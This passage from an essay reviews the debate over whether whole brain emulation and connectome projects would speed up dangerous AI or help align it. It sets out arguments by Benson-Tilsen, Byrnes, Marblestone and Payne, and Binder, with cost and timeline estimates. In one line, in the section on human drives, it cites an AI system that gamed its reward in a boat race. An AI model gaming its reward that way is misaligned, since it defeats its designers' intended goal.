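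The model of fruit fly courtship described earlier gives this argument some support. Training on behaviour alone recovered something of how the fly works, but it reproduced the flies' internal activity only modestly. A model that also had to match a complete wiring map and the results of switching individual neurons on and off would have fewer ways to produce the right behaviour through the wrong mechanism. It is unknown whether enough such constraints exist for a human brain.

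Gap-filling can also add only a limited amount of danger. The more of the system that comes from ordinary training rather than from the brain, the less an AI company gains by copying the system instead of training its own. The risk is greatest if the part copied from the brain does something that training alone wouldn't discover, and the trained part supplies everything else needed to use it.

### The knee curve

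Benson-Tilsen describes the value of emulation research as a "knee curve". The curve plots the benefit to humanity against the share of problems solved on the way to human emulation. It stays below zero for almost its whole length and bends sharply upwards near the end. As a rough guide, he says solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would be quite bad, and solving nearly all of them would be great. Eth's J-curve looks similar but describes the safety of finished systems, not the value of research towards them.

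A simple calculation shows how much the knee curve asks of a project. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a project has a 5 per cent chance of full success, a 50 per cent chance of stopping at a harmful partial result, and a 45 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Let B be the benefit of full success and H the harm from a partial result. Then

expected value = (0.05 × B) − (0.50 × H)

This is positive only if B is more than ten times H. The required ratio is the chance of a harmful partial result divided by the chance of full success, so it changes quickly when either chance changes.

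| Chance of full success (invented) | Chance of a harmful partial result (invented) | Benefit needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50 times the harm |
| 3% | 60% | 20 times the harm |
| 5% | 50% | 10 times the harm |
| 10% | 50% | 5 times the harm |
| 20% | 20% | equal to the harm |

Gap-filling might make partial success (the second row) more likely and full success (the third row) less likely. The formula also treats full success as harmless, but according to Benson-Tilsen, a successful project will also have produced dangerous partial results. If those results do as much harm as they would in a partial success, the benefit in the third row has to be 11 times the harm.

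Whether the project can meet a ratio of ten depends on how high the risk of catastrophe is without it. Suppose that risk is 50 per cent, and full success would cut it to 10 per cent. The benefit is then 40 percentage points, and the project breaks even if a partial result adds 4 points to the risk. If a partial result adds 10 points, the project raises the expected risk by 3 points. If the risk is already 90 per cent and success would again cut it to 10, the project breaks even when a partial result adds 8 points. A partial result can't add more than 10 points in this case, because the risk can't exceed 100 per cent. Someone that pessimistic should therefore support the project unless a partial result would raise the risk above 98 per cent.

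Benson-Tilsen does not favour the gamble, even though he is very pessimistic about AGI and this arithmetic favours it for pessimists, largely because he has another plan that needs time. The overview argues that the best hope is to create many people far more intelligent than anyone alive, mainly by choosing or editing the genomes of embryos, and to let them work out how to handle AGI once they grow up. Anything that brings AGI closer threatens this plan, so for him the harm from a partial result is large even if AGI would be extremely dangerous whenever it came.

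He thinks AGI is more likely to be over twenty years away than under, and assumes that almost nobody agrees with him. For someone who expects AGI within ten years, the genetic plan has little chance of working in any case, so losing a year or two of it matters less.

The harm also depends on whether AI developers would have made the same discovery without the project. If there is an 80 per cent chance that they would have made it at about the same time, the expected harm falls to a fifth. In the third row of the table, a benefit of twice the harm would then be enough.

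### Stopping at a mouse or a chimpanzee

One reader objected that no sensible project would start with a human. It would emulate a fly, then a mouse, then perhaps a small primate, and find out along the way which biological details matter. The reader thought that an emulated mouse would almost certainly never become a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran, and that much the same held for animals up to chimpanzees. In the reader's view, a team that could emulate a chimpanzee accurately could probably emulate a human safely without understanding much more.

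Benson-Tilsen replied that he worries about somebody else taking the model of the mouse's cortex, making it many times larger and training it as an AI system, not about what the emulated mouse would do. If that wouldn't produce anything superhuman, the same question comes up for the small primate and then for the chimpanzee. He finds it hard to believe that nobody could make something dangerous by enlarging and training a model of the chimpanzee's brain.

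Computer hardware wouldn't rule this out. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse's brain needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate, a mouse model enlarged to the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need about 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. By their figures, a leading AI chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the enlarged model would fit on about 4,500 to 9,000 chips, which a large AI company could afford. Running it fast enough to train would be harder, since the human-scale simulation described earlier ran far slower than real time even with simplified neurons.

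The more important uncertainty is whether a bigger mouse cortex would be any cleverer. It might be if the cortex uses a general learning method that improves with size, as artificial neural networks often do. But the added size might not help without the right inputs, drives and long-range connections. Nobody has tested this, so Benson-Tilsen's argument is less certain for the mouse than for the chimpanzee, whose brain is much closer to a human's.

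The reader's second argument was that if an emulated chimpanzee did somehow become superintelligent, it would probably be better aligned than anything that came from scaling up language models. Benson-Tilsen thought this missed the point, because his concern is what other people would do with the chimpanzee model as one ingredient in their own training. The reader also argued, much as the 2008 roadmap did, that progress towards emulation is easy to measure. People of ordinary ability can test an emulated mouse and compare it with a real one. Researchers have no comparably clear test of whether they are getting closer to aligning a superintelligence, and genetic enhancement takes years to show results. Being able to measure progress is a real advantage, but it does more to help careful projects than to restrain careless ones.

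### Whether AI companies would need the help

The same reader doubted that leaks from emulation research would matter, because AI companies are making rapid progress without them. If governments ban AI research, nobody can use the leaked ideas, and if they don't, the companies build superintelligence anyway.

Benson-Tilsen thinks a ban wouldn't fully work either, because authorities can't easily track theoretical work or experiments that need little computing power. New ideas about how to build AGI would gradually make a pause harder to maintain, and emulation research would be one source of them. He also sees a contradiction in the objection. The plan to save the world with an emulation assumes that a human mind in a computer could do something decisive that existing AI can't. It is unclear why anyone needs the emulation unless this is true, and if it is true, the project must at some point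 give a computer an ability that AI companies don't have.

This is a strong reply to people who want emulations for their intelligence, but a weaker one to people who want them because they are easier to trust. An emulation no smarter than existing AI might still be useful for checking the work of AI systems, and it might teach AI developers little.

The reader also pointed out that researchers can inspect every activation in an artificial neural network (the value each unit takes as it runs) and still have no theory of intelligence. It isn't obvious why scanning every neuron in a brain should be more informative. Benson-Tilsen's answer is that AI developers don't need a theory. Once part of a brain's ability is running on a computer, they can copy it and train it further without understanding it. This is believable because today's AI companies have succeeded with networks they don't understand.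 But the answer assumes that somebody has already built a working model. It doesn't show that AI developers could do much with a scan or a wiring map that nobody yet knows how to run.

### Emulating an hour of thought

An emulation might be worth having even if it behaved like a person for only a short time. Such an emulation could reproduce only the fast electrical signals of neurons and leave out the slow changes by which they learn. Its makers wouldn't have to work out the brain's learning rules, so AI developers would have less to take from their work.

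Benson-Tilsen doubts that an emulation without the brain's slow changes would be much use. The emulated person couldn't form new concepts or lasting memories, and in his view couldn't really think. He guesses that an emulation that stayed accurate for a minute would be about as useful as existing language models.

Another reader hoped to get more out of short emulations by combining them. In an arrangement that alignment researchers call HCH, a copy of a person works on a question for a limited time and can pass parts of it to further copies, which can do the same. The reader saw the main benefit as trust, because a human copy could judge the work of the other copies more reliably than an AI system could. The reader thought there was more than a 20 per cent chance that copies lasting six months, arranged this way, could save the world within five years.

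Benson-Tilsen thought 20 per cent was reasonable for an emulation that lasted six months, but only because it would be about as hard to build as one that lasted indefinitely. He expects the arrangement to fail if the emulations last only 30 seconds, because the copies couldn't tell good work from bad well enough and would either let serious mistakes through or reject nearly everything.

When the reader asked how long would be enough, he offered some very tentative guesses. He was quite sceptical of two minutes and still sceptical of thirty. He found the idea just about plausible at somewhere between five and ten hours, though it might use 100 or even 10,000 times more resources than having people do the work. Starting every new copy from a stored copy of someone who had already spent eight hours studying the problem would save some of those resources. He thought a month was probably enough.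 He suggested asking scientists about problems that had taken them six months to solve, and whether colleagues could have finished in another four and a half months if the scientists had written the best possible notes after three months and handed everything over.

The kind of error matters as well as the length of time. The reader suggested that random noise in the timing of neurons' signals might average out, while subtly wrong memories could do much more damage. Benson-Tilsen expects errors worse than random noise, because whole processes would be missing or distorted. The emulated person might fail to learn, or might not dread something that would frighten the original.

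These guesses soften the knee curve a little. If ten hours of accurate human thought were enough, research would start to become useful well before anyone had a complete and permanent emulation. But ten hours of useful work probably requires some learning, and the brain's learning rules are among the things AI developers would most want. The gain is large only if researchers can reproduce a day's worth of learning without discovering how the brain learns over a lifetime.

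### Where he might be wrong

Benson-Tilsen doesn't claim much certainty. He says he is far from an expert in neuroscience, formed most of these opinions recently, and hasn't looked very hard for an emulation plan that would survive his criticisms.

He lists several ways the argument could fail. An emulation of the brain's electrical activity alone might be fairly easy to build, and useful even though it couldn't learn. AI developers might find partial emulations much harder to exploit than he expects. Some combinations of beliefs about the wider strategic situation could also justify a crash programme even if everything else he says is right. Bostrom's conditions from the previous section are one such combination.

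Another possibility is that Flourish, Astera Neuro or a similar group discovers the brain's most important algorithms first but hasn't yet turned them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project would then have little left to reveal, and a race to finish a human emulation might make sense. This would be a desperate situation, and a project that began only then would have very little time.

Benson-Tilsen's last exception is for certain kinds of research, mainly mapping the connections between neurons. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align brain-like AGI, accepts Benson-Tilsen's main conclusion about projects that aim at human emulation but thinks some of these maps would do much more good than harm. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is a small chance that this is right. He is much more confident that a project that achieves human emulation will have produced something dangerous first than he is about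 which part of the work will produce it.

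## The case for mapping the brain's drives and not its cortex

Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen that a project aiming at a human emulation would probably do more harm than good. But he holds that view weakly, and before opposing a specific project he would want to know what it planned to measure and what other people could learn from the results. He thinks some brain data would mostly help people trying to make AI safe. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) makes this case for connectomes ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Byrnes writes that he would happily trade twenty papers on fMRI brain scans for one that traces connections between neurons.

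### Learning and steering

The argument starts from Byrnes's theory that the brain has a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists of the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum, which run large-scale learning algorithms and store what an animal has learned about the world and how to act in it. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It supplies innate drives such as hunger, pain and loneliness, and in people it underlies compassion and other social instincts.

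AI researchers make a similar division in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A chess program might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its programmers write that rule, called the reward function, and a separate algorithm adjusts the program until it wins. Let w be everything the system has learned so far, s its current situation and r the reward. Then

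r = R(s),  new w = U(w, s, r)

where R is the reward function and U is the learning rule. In Byrnes's theory, the steering subsystem computes something like R, the learning subsystem runs U, and the connections within the learning subsystem store w. The formula leaves out some of what the steering subsystem does, since it also controls reflexes such as swallowing.

Byrnes wants researchers to work out the brain's drives first and its learning algorithm second, ideally with a very long gap between them. He thinks that understanding the learning algorithm would lead directly to knowing how to build superhuman AGI. If that came first, developers might want to make the AGI compassionate, but they wouldn't know how. Understanding the drives first is much less dangerous, because drives can't do anything without a learning algorithm to act on.

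Neuroscience is going in the opposite order. According to Byrnes, almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They are interested in the steering subsystem only at the few places where reward signals enter the learning subsystem. They ask how a reward changes what the brain has learned, while Byrnes wants to know how the brain calculates the reward. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand than the steering subsystem because it is much more uniform.

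Recent atlases of the cell types in the mouse brain support the idea that the two subsystems are built differently. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review that adopts the learning and steering division, reports that the deep regions have the greatest variety of cell types. Most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own, while different areas of cortex share most of theirs. Neuroscientists had expected enormous variety in the cortex, and one estimated that it contained as many as a thousand types of neuron. The review also cites experiments in which stimulating particular groups of deep cells in rodents produced thirst, itch or nausea.

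This fits Byrnes's theory quite well, although a count of cell types can't show what a region computes. The thalamus fits less well, because Byrnes puts it in the learning subsystem but the atlases place it among the regions with the most varied cells.

### Weights without the training code

Suppose a company trains a large neural network and publishes its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, but keeps the training code secret. Outsiders then have the weights (w) but not the rule that updated them during training (U), and they can't read that rule off the weights. A weight of 6 might be the result of three steps of 2 or six steps of 1. Billions of weights would give outsiders more clues about the rule, but only indirect ones.

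Byrnes thinks a map of the cortex wouldn't help AI developers much. It would mostly record what one animal had learned by the time it died, and very little of how the animal learned it. He considers the method of learning to be the dangerous part. Language models are already extremely good at applying existing knowledge, so a copy of what a mouse or a person knows wouldn't add much. He worries about the ability to work out something nobody has worked out before.

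The comparison is useful, but it makes Byrnes's case look somewhat stronger than it is. Other developers can do a lot with published weights, because they can run the network and train it further with their own code. Nobody can do this with a cortical connectome yet, but only because nobody has worked out the rules by which the mapped neurons respond. The brain's equivalent of training code, the machinery that changes the connections, is also in the same tissue as the connections, so a good map would show part of it, such as which neurons send signals back to which others. Maps of several animals at different ages might show more. Byrnes accepts that cortical maps would help with U, but claims that the help would be slight.

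Byrnes's other reason for expecting so little help is that the cortex repeats itself. If roughly the same circuit occurs throughout the cortex, a small sample already contains most of what a complete map could reveal about the learning rule. Researchers have published probably hundreds of thousands of papers on the structure of the cortex. They also have atlases of gene activity for every kind of cell in the mouse cortex, and the cubic-millimetre wiring map mentioned earlier. Byrnes thinks a whole-brain map is very unlikely to include anything about a column of cortex that some laboratory hadn't already measured on a small grant. This argument is better than the argument about weights, because it holds even if a map does reveal something about learning.

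### Circuits that occur only once

Neither reason applies to the steering subsystem. Evolution set most of its wiring, so a map of that wiring describes R itself and not just one animal's experience. Its circuits also don't repeat. Byrnes estimates that it contains a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness.

A small sample is therefore almost useless, because a mouse's brain is roughly 500 cubic millimetres and a random cubic millimetre would have about a 1 in 500 chance of including any particular spot. Researchers now study these groups one at a time, and Byrnes estimates that the handful of laboratories doing this work characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. The circuits for hunger are better known than most only because of their connection with obesity.

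Byrnes wants a connectome to show which groups of cells are most worth studying in the laboratory. He doesn't expect it to replace those studies. The raw data doesn't label any group of cells as the source of compassion, so researchers would still need a theory of what to look for, and would then have to test it with experiments.

A wiring map leaves out chemistry that matters a good deal in these regions. Many cells in the steering subsystem communicate through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can affect neurons all over the brain, and the cell atlases show dozens of these signalling systems. Byrnes would therefore prefer maps that also show which cells make each neuropeptide and which have receptors for it. He would also prefer maps of human brains, because he suspects that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

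Byrnes also wants better maps because they might allow emulation to come before other kinds of AGI. Like Bostrom, he thinks work towards emulation would probably produce brain-inspired AI first. But if researchers already had complete human connectomes when they worked out the brain's algorithms, then with enough effort and luck, emulation might arrive a year or two before other AGI. He is otherwise very doubtful about uploading a person. This reason also fits poorly with the rest of his case, because an emulation needs the cortex as well as the drives.

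### Five brains for $150 million

Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne turned this idea into a funding proposal in August 2025. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which sets up nonprofit research organisations with a fixed goal and lifespan, and Payne runs one of them, E11 Bio. Their essay, *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, appeared in a collection from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Byrnes had some part in getting it written.

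Marblestone and Payne ask the US Congress to give the National Science Foundation an extra $30 million a year for five years. The money would pay for a new organisation to map five whole brains and publish the results openly. About $50 million would go on equipment and $100 million on running costs. The brains would come from animals with contrasting social lives:

| Brain | Why Marblestone and Payne chose it |
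|---|---|
| Mouse, one male and one female | standard laboratory animal |
| Prairie vole | forms monogamous pairs |
| Tree shrew | very territorial, and closer to primates |
| Naked mole-rat | lives in unusually cooperative colonies |

In the first year, the organisation would release a pilot map of about ten cubic millimetres. By the end of the second, it would finish mapping the male mouse, with cell types and major neurotransmitters labelled. It would spend the third year labelling reward circuits and building an online viewer for AI laboratories. In the fourth, it would add the other three species and invite alignment researchers to a public event to search the maps for steering circuits.

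Marblestone and Payne want these maps because they think AI developers are designing rewards by guesswork. Companies train language models partly on people's approval or disapproval of their answers. This shapes a model's behavior, but Marblestone and Payne think it may not change the model's hidden goals, and they compare the result to a sociopath who has learned to seem cooperative. A mammal's brain produces several, sometimes competing, reward signals that together keep impulses in check and encourage bonding, parenting and play. Comparing species should show which arrangements of these signals all mammals share and which go with a particular way of living.

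As an invented example, suppose the vole turned out to have a circuit that cancels the reward for aggression whenever the target is its mate. An AI designer might copy this with a separate signal that cancels the reward for finishing a task if the AI deceived someone along the way. Marblestone and Payne don't describe a reward function like this or an experiment to test one. The step from a map to a safer AI matters more than the microscopes, but it is the least developed part of their plan.

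Marblestone and Payne's budget is also very ambitious. They want five brains in five years for $150 million. Balwit's *Barcoding Brains*, an article about E11 Bio, gives an older Wellcome Trust estimate of about $10 billion and 15 years for one mouse brain. E11 Bio was aiming for $100 million and five years.

The proposal relies largely on barcoding to reduce the cost. Researchers use harmless viruses to give each neuron a random combination of protein tags, then swell the tissue and stain the tags in different colours. Software can then recognise a neuron by its colours instead of tracing its thin grey fibres from slice to slice. Paying people to correct the software's mistakes accounted for about 95 per cent of the cost of the fruit fly map, so the savings could be very large, but Balwit reports that nobody yet knows how large. Even at three times the proposed budget, mapping five brains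 would cost less than a twentieth of the older estimate for one.

In 2026 Byrnes correctly mentioned that a White House document on funding priorities had cited the essay. *Science* (Kratsios 2026), a report to the president from the director of the White House science office, suggests that a new kind of federally funded team could map reward and motivation circuits in several small mammals. Kratsios wrote that the maps would provide AI with "a biological reference architecture for building more robust systems", and an endnote to that sentence cites Marblestone and Payne. But he offers the project as a hypothetical example in a chapter about reforming research funding, and the passage commits no money to it.

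The neuroscientists quoted in The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics* were worried about funding, and several feared that large projects with fixed goals would take money from curiosity-driven research, which had already been cut. None of them asked whether the maps would make AI more dangerous.

### Whole brains include the cortex

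Benson-Tilsen doesn't know whether a connectome alone would help AI developers. But a map of a whole brain includes the cortex, and once the map is public, anyone can use it. When a reader asked him about mapping projects meant for alignment, he said that publishing a connectome would probably make a dangerous partial emulation significantly easier to build. Alignment researchers might learn a little from the mouse's drives while someone else enlarged its emulated cortex and trained it.

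Byrnes replies that any damage has mostly been done, because the cortical data that matters is already public. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this argument has some force if the existing mouse data is good enough. But he thinks the human cortex might differ enough from a mouse's to give AI developers new ideas, or to let them build a crude emulation that became capable after training. Nobody can rule this out without the human data. The possibility also counts against the map Byrnes most wants, a human one, because he expects human drives to be the most informative.

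Some of the people who fund and make these maps expect them to help AI. Princeton University (2025) reports that the US intelligence office that helped fund the cubic-millimetre mouse map wanted "to reverse engineer the algorithms of the brain" for use in machine learning. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, describes mapping large brains as "a critical need for making more human-like AI". The proposal in the IFP collection lists energy-efficient, brain-inspired chips among the benefits. These are hopes, some from people trying to raise money, so they are weak evidence that cortical maps will speed up AI, though better evidence that somebody will try to use them for that.

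A project could map only the hypothalamus and brainstem. Kratsios's version could be read as proposing this, since it mentions only reward and motivation circuits. But these regions and the learning subsystem send signals to each other, so a map that stopped at the boundary would miss some of the connections that explain how a drive responds to what an animal has learned. For example, recognising a friend presumably depends on the learning subsystem, and feeling warmly towards the friend depends on both subsystems.

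The choice of method also affects which parts of the brain are mapped first. One reader recalled that the most promising ways to record fine detail from a living brain reach only its outer few millimetres or centimetres. If so, investment in them would produce data on the cortex first and on the drives much later, the order Byrnes wants to avoid. Another reader pointed to ultrasound methods that might reach deeper. Depth is much less of an obstacle for connectomes, because researchers make them from dead tissue.

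### Picking out the safe projects

Benson-Tilsen also doubts that anyone can reliably tell which projects are safe. He points again to the history of alignment research, where many people expected their work to speed up AI only a little and help alignment a lot. Funders couldn't tell in advance which projects would turn out badly, and some that they funded did much more harm than they had expected. He compares the situation to a used-car lot that probably has a good car in it somewhere. A buyer who can't tell which one it is should shop elsewhere. Even after looking at the argument for a particular project, he would give a lot of weight to the poor record of similar ones.

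Byrnes considers this an overreaction. All published alignment work has some tiny chance of bringing AGI closer, so a rule against any such chance would forbid publishing any of it. He suggests asking whether developers need the same knowledge to build AGI. Alignment researchers sometimes publish a discovery without noticing that AGI requires it too. Someone would have made that discovery before AGI anyway, so publishing it early only saves the developers time. But developers can build a powerful learner without understanding human social drives such as compassion, so these drives may never be understood unless somebody studies them deliberately.

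This is a sensible test, and it gives a funder something more definite to check than a researcher's good intentions. But the steering subsystem doesn't pass it completely. The review of cell atlases includes curiosity among the steering subsystem's innate drives, and an AI system with a better version of curiosity might learn faster. Byrnes says only that work on reward functions is almost entirely unnecessary for building AGI and usually doesn't help, which leaves room for a few such exceptions.

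Another of Byrnes's observations supports Benson-Tilsen. He said almost everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous kind of AI research, the search for something more powerful than language models, presents it as good for safety. He believes most of them are sincere and have fooled themselves. He meant this as a reason to doubt that restrictions on AI research would work, since regulators would be fooled too, but a funder choosing between brain-mapping projects could be fooled in the same way.

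### Whether knowing the drives would be enough

Benson-Tilsen thinks research on reward functions is probably safe because it avoids the question of how powerful minds work, and that it will fail partly for the same reason. He believes nobody can understand what values are without understanding reflective stability, which is whether a mind keeps its goals when it examines and changes itself. A mind that can rewrite itself might not keep the drives its designers gave it.

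Byrnes thinks this asks for something impossible and unnecessary. Even in a world where superhuman AI couldn't exist, he argues, people would hand everything over to the next generation without knowing what it would do. They would try to bring their children up well, and they wouldn't think they had failed because they couldn't prove how the children's values would develop. He thinks that making an AI with a good disposition is hard but possible, and that its makers shouldn't expect to predict all its decisions.

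Benson-Tilsen replied that he wasn't asking for a guarantee. He said people can trust the next generation to some extent because its members are human and already have human values. Designing a new kind of mind with values that people would like is a different problem, and he thinks it requires knowing what values are. Byrnes's comparison seems to assume part of what he needs to show, because children are born with a working human steering subsystem, while an AI would have only what its designers had copied.

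Human drives are also far from perfectly reliable. According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, drives that worked well for human ancestors now lead people towards processed sugar, addictive drugs and social media, because the environment has changed faster than the drives could evolve. The review compares this to a well-known AI system that was meant to win a boat race but instead drove in circles collecting bonus points. An AGI would face stranger conditions than any human has. Understanding the drives might let designers correct some of these faults, but only the ones they anticipated.

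The usefulness of the maps also depends on how people build AGI. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that he expected language models to level off before they could transform the world, and he thinks future AGI will probably learn more like the brain does. In the 2026 discussion, another reader doubted that connectomes would do much for either capabilities or alignment, because AI that isn't based on the brain is advancing so quickly. If that reader is right, a public map of the cortex is less dangerous than Benson-Tilsen fears, and a map of the drives is less valuable than Byrnes hopes. The map of the drives might still have some value, since developers also use rewards to train language models.

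### Delaying AGI or preparing for it

Byrnes suspected that these disagreements came from a difference in priorities. Someone who wants above all to delay AGI can oppose anything that reveals how intelligence works and only has to decide how strongly, while someone who wants to solve alignment before AGI arrives has the harder job of sorting useful research from dangerous research. Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen both want more time and more progress on alignment, but they differ in how much of one they would give up for the other.

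Benson-Tilsen said the first description roughly fits him. He makes exceptions for neuroscience that might help raise human intelligence and for work that reveals almost nothing about the brain's algorithms. Byrnes admits that even his ideal connectome project might bring AGI sooner, and says he is sad about that. He thinks the value placed on lost time should be "high but not infinite", so such a project has to offer a lot for alignment in return.

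The trade can be written as a simple condition. Let L be the number of years a project is expected to cost, c the increase in the risk of catastrophe for each year lost, and G the reduction in risk from what the project teaches. The project is worth doing if

G > c × L

Benson-Tilsen wouldn't shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1 per cent chance of solving alignment within ten years, though he admitted these numbers might be unfair to the other side. If that 0.1 per cent is taken as a reduction in risk, he is right whenever a lost year adds more than 0.05 percentage points to the risk, and Byrnes would probably agree. But Byrnes doesn't expect a connectome to shorten the time available by two years. If it had a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of shortening it by one year, and a lost year added one percentage point to the risk, the project would need to reduce the risk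 by only 0.05 points to break even. Much of the dispute is therefore about L, which depends on how much AI developers could learn from a map of the cortex.

They also disagree about c, because they expect different things from the extra years. Benson-Tilsen hopes to use them to raise a generation of much more intelligent people. Byrnes expects those people to be better at both building and aligning AGI, which would leave the overall situation much the same. He also thinks they would still want experimental data that takes decades to collect.

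Byrnes also does not believe that anyone can postpone AGI indefinitely, because that would mean stopping basic AI research everywhere on Earth. He points out that it is still legal to do basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap or let someone make a plague in a garage, and nobody is responsible for checking. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a permanent halt is unrealistic, but he thinks that a treaty, professional norms and social stigma could together make researchers afraid to share ideas about AGI, and that this might delay AGI significantly. Byrnes considers that extraordinarily unlikely.

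A connectome would be more useful if AGI is more than twenty years away, as Benson-Tilsen thinks it probably is. Byrnes puts the chance of that a little below 50 per cent. He imagines a basic human connectome in about 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short or the technology proves difficult, followed by years of work to interpret it. There would be time for that work only if AGI arrives fairly late. If AGI arrives within ten years, maps of the five small mammals might be ready before it, but a human map probably wouldn't be.

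## The case that emulation comes too late to matter

If AGI arrives within ten years, a human emulation will probably be far from ready. Damon Binder therefore concludes that emulation is neither a serious danger nor much help. He makes this argument in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo he posted on LessWrong as djbinder on 28 April 2026. Binder has a doctorate in physics and researches biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, according to his staff profile there, *Damon Binder*. He worked on the memo with the AI model Claude, which wrote most of the appendices. Much of the arithmetic below comes from those appendices. It mostly holds up, but some inputs are little better than guesses.

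### Scanning the brain

Binder measures the work of scanning in microscope-years, the amount one microscope does in a year of continuous use. The mouse figures for expansion microscopy follow from the rates he gives.

| Method | Mouse brain (microscope-years) | Human brain (microscope-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 80 | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, existing equipment | about 370 | 900,000 |
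| Expansion microscopy, faster optics that nobody has yet adapted | about 7 | 16,000 |

A good electron microscope would take roughly 80 years to image a mouse brain. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the brain's 500 cubic millimetres contain about 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, and the microscope images up to 200 million of them a second. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, and Binder estimates that scanning one this way would cost around $100 billion.

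His figure of twenty microscopes scanning a mouse brain in four years is a projection, though he writes as if it had already been done. Max Schons's essay for Asimov Press cites a similar Wellcome Trust figure of twenty microscopes running for about five years. The electron microscopy figures double at the slower end of Binder's range, 100 million voxels a second.

For expansion microscopy, he starts from a laboratory that imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of tissue in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. A different design collects voxels 56 times faster, which would reduce the time for a human brain to 16,000 microscope-years. At up to $250,000 each, 16,000 of these microscopes would cost about $4 billion and finish in a year. But the faster design is too coarse to trace wiring, so the scanning estimate depends on somebody combining its speed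 with the sharpness of the slower one, and this is the estimate's weakest input. Extra labels would also raise the cost, because one pass shows only four to six proteins. If modellers needed twenty, the scan would take about four passes and cost nearer $16 billion.

The appendix wrongly gives 16 centimetres as the width of a one-millimetre block of tissue after it swells sixteenfold. The correct width is 16 millimetres, so the appendix overstates the volume of gel by a factor of a thousand. The mistake makes the laboratory look harder to build than it would be, but has little effect on the rest of the argument.

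After the scan, someone has to correct the software's tracing. In the human sample described earlier, this took experts more than 3.5 hours per neuron, so a human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours. Google's tracing tool PATHFINDER cuts the work about 80-fold, according to Asimov Press. That would still leave nearly 4 billion hours, or a year's work for almost two million people. Binder assumes that AGI would do this work.

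### Working out the rules

The cost of functionalisation is much less certain. Binder thinks the fast part, how a neuron responds within milliseconds, is probably manageable. He calls the slow changes over hours and days "the critical uncertainty". A model that leaves them out can't learn, and one that gets them slightly wrong may not stay the same person for long. Antidepressants and lack of sleep act on the molecular machinery behind these changes and can noticeably alter how people feel and remember. An emulation with inaccurate rules for them might be "effectively drunk or insane".

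The most direct way to find the rules is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, preserve them after a set time and measure their molecules. Each measurement costs $30 to $100 and shows only one moment, because measuring the molecules destroys the cell. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million $5 billion to $10 billion. Ten billion could cost as much as $1 trillion.

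Nobody knows how many measurements a project would need. Researchers worked out a classic learning rule for one type of synapse from about a hundred recordings, while detailed models of single chemical pathways took between 1,000 and 10,000 measurements. Binder assumes that the human brain has between 100 and 1,000 types of neuron, as defined by gene activity. With 1,000 types and 1,000 measurements each, a project would need a million measurements. It would need many more if a neuron's rules depended heavily on which other neurons surround it. Binder's range for the number of types might also be too low. The male fruit fly map has 11,691 types, though neurons in a wiring map are also sorted by shape and connections. According to Binder, nobody has tried to work out the full rules for even one type of neuron.

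Researchers could also simulate the molecules instead of measuring them. One published simulation took about 2,400 hours on one processor core to model ten seconds of activity in a single dendritic spine (a tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse forms). Simulating the minutes or hours that learning takes, with more of the chemistry, would cost between $20,000 and $2 million per virtual measurement. A project would need fewer simulations than laboratory measurements, because each simulation records every molecule at every moment, but laboratory work is cheaper at present prices. Binder thinks superhuman AI could make simulation the cheaper option, because it could improve the algorithms but couldn't make neurons grow much faster.

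### When an emulation could be ready

Schons is more hopeful about emulation than Binder, but his dates support Binder's argument. In his essay for Asimov Press, he expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, his optimistic estimate is that the first convincing mouse emulation would arrive in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion. He estimates that a human emulation would arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He adds that the mouse and human budgets could each easily be ten times too low, and that the mouse emulation could take another ten years and the human one another 20 to 50. A 50-year delay would push the first human emulation to the late 2090s.

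Even the optimistic budget assumes that prices will fall. Schons estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. Making one for $1 billion would require the cost per neuron to fall to about one cent, and proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 for a rodent neuron. He also expects the first emulations to be built from data on many individuals. The emulation he dates to the late 2040s therefore wouldn't be a copy of a particular person, so it wouldn't serve plans that depend on copying someone trustworthy.

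The timing argument depends at least as much on forecasts of AGI as on microscope technology. Binder expects AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, so he sees almost no overlap between its timeline and that of emulation. For Benson-Tilsen, who thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over twenty years away, the two could plausibly arrive in the same decade.

AGI would speed up brain emulation too, but not instantly. Neurons take one to three months to mature in a dish, and chemical preparation of a brain takes several weeks. Binder thinks the main steps have to happen largely one after another:

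| Step after AGI arrives | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the neurons' rules | 3 months | 12 months |
| Test the method on a mouse | 2 months | 4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 months | 4 months |
| Total | 7 months | 20 months |

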